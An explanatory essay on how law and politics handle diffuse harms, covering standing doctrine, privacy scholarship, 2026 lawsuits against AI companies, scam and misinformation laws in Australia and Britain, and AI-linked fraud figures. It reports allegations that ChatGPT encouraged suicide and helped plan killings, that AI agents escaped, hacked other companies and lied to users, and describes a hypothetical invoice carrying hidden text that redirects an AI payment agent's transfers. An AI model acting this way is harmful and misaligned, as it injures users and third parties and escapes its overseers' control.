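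Congress has tried to make some hard-to-count harms easier to litigate by setting damages in advance, so that a victim need not prove a loss. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), an unemployed man sued under this act because a people-search website had described him as well-off and employed. The Supreme Court held that a person can sue over a breach of a statute only if the breach caused concrete harm. It sent the case back to a lower court, which found that he had suffered such harm.

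The Court went further in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders an extra service that compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of a false match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files.

During the roughly seven months the case covered, TransUnion sent 1,853 class members' alerts to third parties and kept the other 6,332 members' alerts on file. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a 5–4 majority that the 1,853 could sue and the 6,332 could not, SCOTUSblog reported. The appeals court had allowed the whole class to recover because everyone in it faced a "material risk of harm", according to the law firm Goodwin (2021).

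According to Oyez's summary, Kavanaugh asked whether the harm resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. He reasoned that sending a lender a false terrorist alert resembles defamation, but keeping one on file is like writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. Looking for old equivalents makes sense for judges who want to avoid inventing rights, but it is bound to make new kinds of harm harder to establish.

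The ruling removed more than three-quarters of the class, although TransUnion had been equally careless about all of them. Whether a lender happened to request someone's report in those seven months is a fair way to decide who deserves compensation, but a poor measure of how badly TransUnion behaved.

Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenting justices, suggested that TransUnion might have won "a pyrrhic victory", because plaintiffs could bring such claims in state court and the company could no longer move them to federal court. KMK Law's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* also predicted more state suits, since standing rules vary by state. The Supreme Court's limits on standing don't bind state courts, where the largest AI cases of 2026 have gone.

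### How broad is privacy harm?

The Supreme Court decided *TransUnion* while privacy scholars were debating whether courts misunderstand harm. In *Privacy Harms*, law professors Citron and Solove (2022) argue that they do. Many privacy violations cause each person only a little frustration or anxiety, but the total harm is serious because many companies commit them against many people. Judges see almost none of this harm because they look at one plaintiff at a time. The harms Citron and Solove list range from physical and financial injury to damage to relationships and to people's control over their own choices.

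Citron and Solove also think that courts often require harm when it is irrelevant. A court needs to know what a plaintiff lost if the suit is meant to compensate them, but not if it is meant to make a company obey the law. They want courts to match the remedy to the suit's purpose. On their view, judges could have ordered TransUnion to fix its matching system whether or not a given alert had reached a lender. Their earlier article, *Risk and Anxiety* (Solove and Citron, 2018), calls the harms of data breaches "intangible, risk-oriented, and diffuse" and points out that courts accept injuries of this kind in other areas of law.

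Ryan Calo, another law professor, had offered a narrower account in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), which recognises two kinds of harm. Subjective harm is the feeling of being watched against one's wishes, and objective harm is the unexpected or forced use of information about a person against that person. He compares them to assault and battery, because subjective harm is largely the fear of objective harm. A lender's use of a false alert to refuse Ramirez a car is objective harm. Among the 6,332, Calo's account would probably cover those who knew about the alert and felt watched, but not the error itself.

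Calo's boundary is useful because courts need a way to reject claims, and judges can't use harm to sort cases if every unwelcome use of data counts as one. But his account, like the FTC's test, covers effects on particular people. It leaves little room for cases where people across a society share less or trust institutions less, even though none of them feels watched. Citron and Solove are more convincing on deterrence, because a strict harm requirement lets a company escape most of the consequences of a mistake it made thousands of times.

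The requirement also affects what plaintiffs complain about. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, a discussion of Citron and Solove's article describes plaintiffs pleading trivial financial losses as a pretext for larger, more general harms. The court then spends its time on the small loss, and the remedy may do little about the larger harm.

### The states sue OpenAI

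State attorneys general have an easier time, because they can enforce their states' consumer laws in state court without having been injured themselves. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state's lawyers repeat the unfairness test almost word for word, alleging that ChatGPT's injuries to Floridians are substantial, that users could not reasonably have avoided them and that no benefits outweigh them.

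Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman centres on injuries to identifiable people on known dates. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged people to kill themselves and helped others plan killings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes the case of Phoenix Ikner, who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 after more than 200 exchanges with the chatbot, including questions about his gun and about when the student union was busiest. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation.

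Florida also alleges that users have lost critical thinking skills, but its evidence for this is much thinner. It cites an MIT Media Lab study in which 83% of people who wrote with AI could not remember a passage they had just written. That result covers one writing task and is weak evidence that Floridians in general are thinking less well. If this were Florida's only allegation, the state would struggle to show "substantial injury". Because it also alleges several deaths, it can include this claim without weakening its case.

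Two features of Florida's case suit diffuse harm better. One is a claim of public nuisance, which the complaint defines as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". This old doctrine protects rights that people hold in common, so the state can point to damage to the public as a whole. But courts have been wary of extending it to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

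The other is the penalty, which is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, regardless of losses. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, and if a court treated each of one million misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. The number of users misled would then matter more than the injury to them, though courts have discretion over how to count violations and rarely impose anything near such a maximum.

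Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. Seven have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026): Iowa, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Montana, Arkansas and West Virginia. The other is Arizona. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), and they rely on general consumer protection law, although some states now have separate laws on companion chatbots. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached users in suicide and violence.

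The states have added much larger harms to these. They accuse OpenAI of creating rogue AI agents that hacked other companies and lied to users, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". No consumer has suffered that injury, but the states can include it in a deception claim by alleging that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests its products.

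OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but conceded that no system can be perfect. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that, according to the company, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is weak evidence, since the alleged victims were presumably among the heaviest users. The company has a better point about timing, because it released a version for teenagers with stronger protections in August, and the states' examples may all be older than that. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

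OpenAI also wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company", and it has some reason to worry about being singled out. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media, many times the total of all DSA fines so far. Individual teenagers would struggle to prove harm from compulsive use, but the states obtained the settlement by suing together under ordinary consumer law. This counts against the claim that measurable harms always attract penalties first, although no court imposed the payment.

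### Extinction risk and lost staff time

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, among them Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They seek only an injunction, not damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with countable events, such as the July escape in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. It then turns to the risk of catastrophe, mostly quoting the companies themselves. Anthropic had told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

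California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that break some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits list five practices they call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and the development of superintelligence. They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems.

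A private plaintiff must also have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. Until 2004 anyone could sue on behalf of the general public without having lost anything, which would have suited a harm that threatens everyone. Some lawyers used this power to force settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and voters added the loss requirement by passing Proposition 64. As with the FTC in the 1970s, a broad power led to abuse, and the fix made diffuse harms harder to litigate.

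ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from advanced AI. This argument could succeed. In 2023, in a suit by the California Medical Association against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet the injury requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending isn't part of the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that advocacy groups cannot gain standing to sue by spending money to campaign against something.

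So a case about the possible end of humanity depends first on four charities' staff costs. This is an extreme version of the pretext that Jotwell's reviewer described, and the companies will probably argue that the charities would have campaigned on AI anyway.

By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. If the nonprofits prove a loss, they will still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry. California judges can decline to issue an order under this law if it would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, which they may prefer to leave to legislators.

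## Why did scam laws pass where misinformation laws failed?

Legislators can act on a diffuse harm without proving an injury, but they need the votes, and in Australia and Britain they have struggled to win enough. Governments in both countries proposed rules on scams and on harmful but legal speech at about the same time, and only the scam rules became law. Many US states passed rules on deceptive election media, but courts blocked some of them.

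There are three common explanations. The first is that officials can count scam losses. The second is that banks, which often have to refund victims, want social media platforms to do more, while no comparable industry gains from misinformation rules. The third is that rules on misinformation make the state a judge of lawful speech.

### Two Australian bills

Australia offers a close comparison because the same government put a misinformation bill and a scams bill to the same parliament. The House of Representatives passed the misinformation bill on 7 November 2024, the day the government introduced the scams bill, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Scams Prevention Framework Bill 2025* (2025). The government dropped the misinformation bill 17 days later. The scams bill passed both houses on 13 February 2025, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Scams Prevention Framework legislation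 passes parliament* (2025).

According to Fraser and Murphy's briefing for members of parliament, *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024), the first bill would have required platforms to publish their risk assessments, their policies on misinformation and their plans for teaching users to recognise it. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) could have approved binding industry codes and, if those failed, imposed its own standards. The maximum penalty was 2% of global turnover for breaching a code and 5% for breaching a standard, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Australian government releases new misinformation and disinformation bill* (2024). For a company of Meta's size, 5% would be about US$8 billion.

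The bill defined misinformation as content that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. It listed six such harms: election interference, damage to public health, vilification, deliberate physical injury, imminent damage to infrastructure or emergency services, and imminent harm to the economy. It exempted parody, professional news, and reasonable academic, artistic, scientific or religious material.

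The scams law requires banks, telecoms companies and social media companies to prevent, detect, disrupt, respond to and report scams. The Australian Government's *Parliament passes world-leading scams prevention framework* gives examples of what later rules may require, such as platforms verifying their advertisers. Mondaq's *Australia passes landmark scam prevention legislation* reports penalties of up to A$50 million per offence, although the act allows more if a company's gain or turnover is large enough.

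Both bills left much of the detail to later codes. Critics of the misinformation bill saw this as a dangerous grant of discretion, while Clayton Utz's *The Scam Prevention Framework is now here* called it "built-in flexibility" in the scams bill.

The government and the opposition passed the scams law together. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles customers' disputes with banks, had asked for its "urgent passage". The main complaint was that the law was too weak because it does not require companies to compensate victims (Information Age, *Undercooked scam reforms rushed through parliament*, 2025). The consumer group CHOICE welcomed the law but wanted more safeguards (*New rules force big businesses to combat scams*, 2025).

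The misinformation bill had supporters too. The Parliament of Australia's *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers* lists ACMA, the Department of Home Affairs and the campaign group Reset Tech among those who favoured its transparency duties. ACMA had found the industry's voluntary code too weak. The strongest sanction available was removal as a signatory, and X was removed in November 2023 for failing to give the public a way to report breaches of its misinformation policies.

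The Coalition, the conservative opposition, had promised a misinformation law when it was in government in 2022, but it later opposed this one. The Greens argued in their dissenting report that the bill let platforms "controlled by the likes of Elon Musk" decide what was true, and that its news exemption protected Rupert Murdoch's outlets. They wanted a general duty on platforms to make their services safe. The government needed the support of one of these two blocs in the Senate and had neither. Parliament of Australia's *Chair's Foreword* describes widespread agreement that there was a problem but no agreement on how to solve it.

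### The case against the misinformation bill

Dave Sharma, a Liberal senator, made the fullest free-speech objection. In *Senator Sharma's Additional Comments*, he wrote that the bill might cure the disease of misinformation, but "at the expense of killing the patient: a free and liberal society". Because its broad definition covered opinion and commentary as well as fact, a platform facing a fine of several billion dollars would take down anything that might count as misinformation. The platform would have much less reason to protect lawful posts, so dissent could disappear without any official ordering it. He thought a modern Galileo would "almost certainly" be cancelled, and that societies advance because people can challenge received wisdom, including on the rights of minorities and the status of women.

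Roberts, of the populist One Nation party, argued more bluntly in *Senator Roberts' Additional Comments* that a government that decides what counts as misinformation will favour its own version of the truth.

Supporters replied that the bill did not contain the powers critics described. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House, pointed out that ACMA could not fine ordinary users, and could not order platforms to remove content unless it was disinformation spread by inauthentic means such as bots or troll farms. Her reply is stronger against Roberts than against Sharma, whose argument depends on what platforms would do to avoid a fine. Sharma's prediction is plausible, but it can't be tested because the bill was withdrawn.

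In *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Bill 2024* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission accepted that misinformation can damage social cohesion and democratic processes, but warned that people may apply the label opportunistically. It had also objected to an earlier draft of the bill because "reasonably likely" and "contribute to" set a low bar. Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer, noted that experts disagree and that their consensus changes.

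International human rights law allows a state to restrict speech only where the restriction is necessary for a listed purpose, such as protecting public health. The UN's special rapporteur on free expression has said that banning false information is not a legitimate aim in itself. Fraser and Murphy quote the factors that decide whether a restriction is necessary: how directly the speech causes the harm, and how severe and immediate the harm is.

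These factors nearly define a measurable harm. A lie that empties a bank account meets them easily, while thousands of lies that each slightly lower trust in elections may never meet them, even if together they do more damage. So the free-speech explanation overlaps with the one about countable losses.

The scams law also encourages platforms to remove too much, since a platform that fears a fine for missing a scam will block some honest advertisers. But a blocked advertiser loses some sales and can complain. When a platform removes an unpopular opinion about vaccines, people who never saw it may lose something too.

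### Britain kept the fraud duties

In Britain, rules on scams and misinformation were once in the same bill. The Online Safety Bill of March 2022 would have required the largest platforms to assess the risk to adults of certain legal but harmful content. The government's proposed list included abuse, material promoting self-harm, and demonstrably false health claims, such as telling people that drinking bleach cures cancer. Platforms would have had to state in their terms of service how they would treat this content and follow those terms, but they would not have had to remove any of it.

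Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate to lead the Conservative Party, called this "legislating for hurt feelings". Michelle Donelan, the new culture secretary, dropped the duty in November 2022, saying it would push platforms to remove lawful speech. She kept the protections for children and added tools that let adults filter what they see.

The fraud duties became stricter over the same period. The 2021 draft left out paid advertising, through which much investment fraud reaches its victims. Consumer groups, banks and Martin Lewis, a financial journalist whose face scammers often use, campaigned to include it, and ministers agreed in March 2022. The final act, passed in October 2023, requires the largest platforms to have systems that prevent fraudulent advertisements. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

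The advertising duty, which survived, was the tougher of the two, because a platform could have met the "legal but harmful" duty by announcing that it allowed the content. But it has been slow to take effect because it applies only to services on a register that Ofcom planned to publish in 2025 and then postponed.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator first planned a cap of £415,000 per claim but lowered it to £85,000, which it expected to cover more than 99% of cases. In the first nine months, firms returned about £112 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, compared with 67% in 2023, when refunds depended largely on a voluntary code.

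Payment refund rules assume that a fraudster deceives a person. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a hypothetical small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices. A fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so. The bank could argue that the business had authorised the payment, which would rule out a refund for unauthorised payments. The scheme for tricked transfers may not apply either, because it covers deceiving "a consumer" and the fraudster deceived software. The loss can be measured exactly, but the rules do not specify who should bear it.

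### What the banks wanted

British banks had a financial reason to care about scam advertisements well before refunds became compulsory. Most large banks joined a voluntary refund code in 2019, so they were already paying for frauds that began on other companies' platforms. UK Finance, their trade body, regularly publishes the share of transfer scams that start online, usually around 70% or more, and argues that technology companies should help pay. The banks have so far succeeded in getting duties imposed on platforms, but not in getting platforms to contribute to the refunds.

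In 2023 Australia's financial regulator found that the country's four largest banks repaid only 2% to 5% of their customers' scam losses. Consumer groups wanted British-style refunds. The banks resisted, adopted their own Scam-Safe Accord and argued that platforms and telecoms companies should share responsibility. The law largely took the banks' approach.

Lobbying probably explains more about who pays under each law than about why either law passed. A law that matches what an industry wanted is only weak evidence that the industry's lobbying produced it. Ministers had their own reasons to act on scams, and spreading the duties across the companies involved is sensible policy.

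The misinformation bill had no backer with comparable money at stake. The closest was perhaps the Australian Forest Products Association, which supported tightening the voluntary code. The platforms' trade group, Digital Industry Group Inc., opposed compulsory media literacy plans because the requirement would also apply to low-risk sites, such as ones that collect reviews or information about road conditions. Snap, which owns Snapchat, said complex rules favour the largest firms because they have the largest compliance teams.

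### American laws on election deepfakes

Legislators in the United States have been much more willing to act on one diffuse harm, election deepfakes. Texas and California passed the first laws on them in 2019, and by the end of 2023 only five states had one. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that by March 2026 more than half the states had banned deceptive AI-generated campaign media or required a disclaimer on it. Public trackers put the number at about 28.

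California's AB 2839 lasted about two weeks before Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of it in *Kohls v. Bonta* in October 2024. The law banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, including AI-generated videos of candidates, in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged it after making a fake campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy.

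Mendez reasoned that because AB 2839 restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that the law served a compelling interest by the narrowest practical means. He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. But the US Constitution generally protects even false statements unless they cause a legally recognised harm, as defamation and fraud do, and AB 2839 also covered content that was merely likely to hurt a candidate's electoral prospects. Critics could answer a misleading video with more speech, which would restrict nobody. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen. Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and left in force only a disclosure rule for audio recordings.

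In August 2025 he struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block or label such content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. In January 2026 a federal court in Hawaii blocked that state's election deepfake law after the satirical site The Babylon Bee sued. Curl and Rozenshtein write that the courts in both states were concerned that broad laws would discourage parody and satire.

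A challenge to Minnesota's ban stalled in early 2025. The judge did not have to decide whether the ban was constitutional because she found that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside it and that his fellow plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. Most of the other state laws remain in force. Some require only a disclaimer, which is easier to defend, and others may not have faced a serious challenge yet.

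Curl and Rozenshtein also report that nearly all states have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent. These laws have faced much less resistance. The victim is identifiable and few people defend the images, although there is no agreed way to measure the loss.

### Testing the explanations

The table also includes Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which the government passed with the Coalition's support within a week of withdrawing the misinformation bill.

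| Proposal | Countable loss | Industry that gains | Restricts lawful speech by adults | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: misinformation | Mostly not | No | Yes | Withdrawn, Nov 2024 |
| Australia: scams | Yes | Banks | Very little | Passed, Feb 2025 |
| Australia: age limit for social media | No | No obvious one | Not directly | Passed, Nov 2024 |
| UK: "legal but harmful" content | No | No | Indirectly | Dropped, Nov 2022 |
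| UK: fraudulent advertising | Yes | Banks | Very little | Passed, Oct 2023 |
| US states: election deepfakes | No | No | Yes | Passed in over half of states; blocked in two |
| US states: sexual deepfakes | No agreed unit | No | Very little | Passed in nearly all states |

Countable losses helped the scams bill even though estimates varied, because every estimate was large and in dollars. Cyber Daily's *Australian Parliament passes Scams Prevention Framework* reported losses of A$318 million in 2024. Insurance Business' *Australia records over $2 billion in annual scam losses* gives a figure more than six times as large, probably because it combines reports to several agencies, while the smaller figure covers a single reporting service. Ministers often quoted a combined total of A$2.7 billion for 2023.

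None of the many numbers in the misinformation debate measured harm. TikTok removed 28,511 items in Australia in 2023 for breaking its misinformation policies, and Facebook showed warnings on more than 9.2 million. Surveys found that about three-quarters of Australians were concerned about misinformation. *Dissenting Report from Senator David Pocock* noted that missing data made it hard to tell how much social media was increasing polarisation.

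Still, three of the five measures that passed had no countable loss to justify them, so a loss figure is not essential. Support from a wealthy industry is not essential either, since neither the age limit nor the deepfake laws had an obvious commercial sponsor.

Whether a proposal restricted lawful speech fits the outcomes best. All three proposals that did so failed in parliament or lost in at least some courts, and the other four passed. Seven proposals are too few to prove much, and a different selection might show a less clear pattern. The age limit is also hard to classify, because it cuts children off from a great deal of lawful speech and requires some adults to prove their age.

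The American laws show that concern about free speech does not always stop legislators. Election deepfakes may have been easier to legislate against than misinformation in general because they have an identifiable victim, the candidate, and most of the people voting on these laws are candidates themselves. The free speech objection became decisive only when a plaintiff raised it in a court that could block the law. Australia's constitution protects political communication less strongly, so opponents there relied mainly on votes in the Senate.

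### How much fraud involves AI?

In November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year, according to Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). City of London Police (2026), the lead force on fraud, reported a similar rise. Reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose 395%, from 193 in the 2024–25 financial year to 956 in 2025–26, and losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. RUSI, citing the same police assessment, puts the rise at 370%.

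These reports depend on victims noticing the AI and mentioning it. If more people had heard of deepfakes by 2026, more victims would have mentioned AI even if the frauds had not changed. Some victims also learn of AI's role only afterwards. In one report that the police describe, a victim invested after watching a celebrity's apparent endorsement, then found warnings suggesting that AI had generated the video. The reporting service also changed during the comparison, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) describes this change and explains that the 31% rise in investment fraud reports that year, to 34,673, was not solely due to more fraud.

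Better labelling could explain most of the recorded rise in AI-assisted investment fraud in Britain. Suppose AI played a part in one in ten investment frauds in both years, or about 2,600 cases and then 3,500. If 7% of those victims mentioned AI in the first year and 28% in the second, the police would have recorded almost exactly the rise they did, even though the true number of cases grew by only about a third. The one-in-ten share is hypothetical, but the published figures don't rule it out.

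The American figures show no trend yet, because the FBI first counted AI-related complaints in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion lost to all online crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total, or about 7% of all investment scam losses reported to the FBI. In Britain, the police figure for all AI-linked fraud equals only about 1% of investment fraud losses. Criminals in both countries have the same tools, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two agencies collect and label reports.

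The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI, so its count could be too low or too high. The bureau thinks many victims never realise that AI was involved. But the count would also include someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading robot", even if the scammer used nothing more advanced than a website. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to only about 13,500 complaints, although the FBI assigns each complaint a single type.

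There is firmer evidence that fraud as a whole is growing. In 2025, Americans told the Federal Trade Commission they had lost $15.9 billion to fraud, 27% more than the year before, according to *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026). Britain's National Crime Agency judged in its *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026) that the threat had probably increased between 2023 and 2025. To isolate AI's contribution, analysts would have to apply the same test for AI to a random sample of reports from each year. The result would not affect most victims' refunds, but it would help legislators decide whether voice and video generators need their own fraud rules.

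## How do victims, organised interests and sudden events set the order of regulation?

Fraud costs Australia's banks money and takes up staff time, so they had good reason to lobby over the scams bill. Misinformation affects many more people, but hardly any of them lose enough to hire a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have a little.

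### A dollar each

Suppose 1,000 people lose $10,000 each, or $10 million in all, and 100 million people lose $1 each, or $100 million in all. Making a complaint takes $50 worth of time and effort. Anyone in the small group has reason to complain if the chance of getting the money back is better than one in 200. Nobody in the large group has reason to complain even if success is certain, though the group has lost ten times as much.

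The problem remains when one complaint would help everybody. Suppose each complaint raises by one percentage point the chance that a regulator will make the company refund all its victims. If 1,000 people lost $10,000 each, a complaint is worth $100 to the person who makes it and $100,000 to the group. If 100 million people lost $1 each, it is worth one cent to the person and $1 million to the group. Everyone in the large group would rather somebody else complained, which economists call free-riding, so nobody complains, even though a complaint there would be worth more in total. An official who relies on complaints to find harm will notice the small group's losses and miss the large group's.

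A regulator can add up small losses itself, as the FTC's footnote on small harms allows, but it has to notice them first. Companies that cause the harm also benefit when the losses are spread thinly. If a rule would save the public $100 million and cost five firms $10 million each, every firm has good reason to fight it, while each person it protects has little reason to defend it.

Theories like Olson's, taken alone, would predict few laws against air pollution. The political scientist R. Shep Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, calls them "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". American environmental groups survived partly on grants, court-awarded legal fees and free calendars for members, but mostly on small donations from people who believed in the cause. They also found that they didn't have to organise most voters, as long as politicians feared that someone could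 rouse them. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader showed how to create this fear by labelling votes in Congress as anti-consumer and leaving journalists and election challengers to spread the label.

### Who gains and who pays

James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, thought economists had oversimplified regulation, particularly with the theory that industries capture the agencies meant to control them. In the late 1970s he sent students to study how government agencies worked, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He sorted policies into four types by whether their benefits and their costs each fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many.

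| Wilson's name | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Concentrated | Spread | The US Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines from new competitors for decades, and passengers paid higher fares |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Spread | Concentrated | The Clean Air Act of 1970 made carmakers cut exhaust emissions for everyone's benefit |
| Interest group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | Unions and employers fight over workplace safety rules |
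| Majoritarian politics | Spread | Spread | The Sherman Act of 1890 banned monopolistic practices across the economy |

AI's effects on trust fit entrepreneurial politics best. A rule requiring voice-cloning companies to check whether a speaker had agreed to be cloned would slightly benefit everyone who uses a phone, while a handful of companies would bear most of the cost. The fit isn't perfect, because some of the cost would reach ordinary users, who might lose cheap or free voice tools. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, such proposals usually fail unless somebody organises the people who would benefit.

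People could see smog, and the campaigners behind the Clean Air Act could promise that the car industry, which had caused much of it, would pay to remove it. A campaign for trust would lack these advantages, because distrust of phone calls is harder to see and has no such obvious culprit.

The textbook chapter also disputes Wilson's categories. It argues that politics itself affects who benefits from a policy and who bears the burden, so it classifies policies by whether each side is organised. On this view, pollution control has become interest group politics, since environmentalists now have staff and lawyers. Protecting trust in phone calls could also become interest group politics. Banks, clinics and delivery firms need people to answer their calls, and if enough of them decided that voice cloning was driving customers away, they could provide the organisation that individual phone users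 lack.

### Sudden events and short attention

A disaster can draw much of the attention that organisers would otherwise have to build. Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters affect policy, describes a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests worse to come, and that the public and officials learn about at nearly the same time. The timing matters because companies and agencies lose the chance to handle the problem quietly. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland also found that an event has less effect on policy when no organised group has a proposal ready.

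Sudden events can speed up action on diffuse harms too. On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. The ruling made most such calls illegal unless the recipient had agreed to them. The commission could move quickly because it only had to interpret an existing law. The gradual decline that Müller found in listeners' ability to recognise real voices has no single event like this to prompt action.

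Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first a problem exists but few people care about it. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is confident that government can solve it. People realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the problem settles into a long period of occasional attention. Downs thought that institutions created during the enthusiastic stage often outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of this and found that government organisations changed most during or immediately after the peak of public concern. This is only a correlation, and launching a new agency also draws attention to its subject. A harm that builds up slowly may never have a peak of public concern.

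The textbook chapter recommends that opponents of a rule respond to a shock by delaying, for instance by asking for more study, until the public loses interest. This tactic should work especially well against rules on diffuse harms, because the evidence on those harms is thin, so a request for more study sounds reasonable. Reformers in the 1970s prepared for public attention to fade by writing strict deadlines into environmental laws and letting citizens sue over violations. Melnick argues that these measures helped keep the Environmental Protection Agency active after the enthusiasm of the first Earth Day had waned.

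### Does a single face matter?

One popular explanation, which leaves out most of this politics, is that people, including legislators, care more about one victim they can picture than about thousands they can't. In 1987, when a small girl known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas, the public sent her family more than $700,000, which could have paid for preventive care for hundreds of other children.

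Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. It is hard to test because a name or photograph also gives people information they may respond to. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided the problem by varying only when the victim was chosen. They gave 76 students $10 each, took the money back from half of them by lottery, and let the others share their $10 with one of the losers. Some students drew their loser's number before deciding how much to give and others drew it afterwards, but nobody learned who the person was. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

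In a field experiment, Small and Loewenstein asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate part of a $5 payment to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. People gave $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already picked a family and $2.33 when it said the charity had not yet picked one. The difference was barely statistically significant.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) compared donations from 121 people who had just earned $5. Those who saw a picture and short description of a hungry girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Telling people about this bias cut donations to the girl to $1.36 and did not increase donations in response to the statistics. A photograph may also increase donations only when it shows one person. *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) found that identification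 made much less difference when the victims were a group of eight.

These were small studies, and larger ones have mostly failed to find the effect. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in people's willingness to help. The three largest experiments, including one with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies to correct for journals favouring positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

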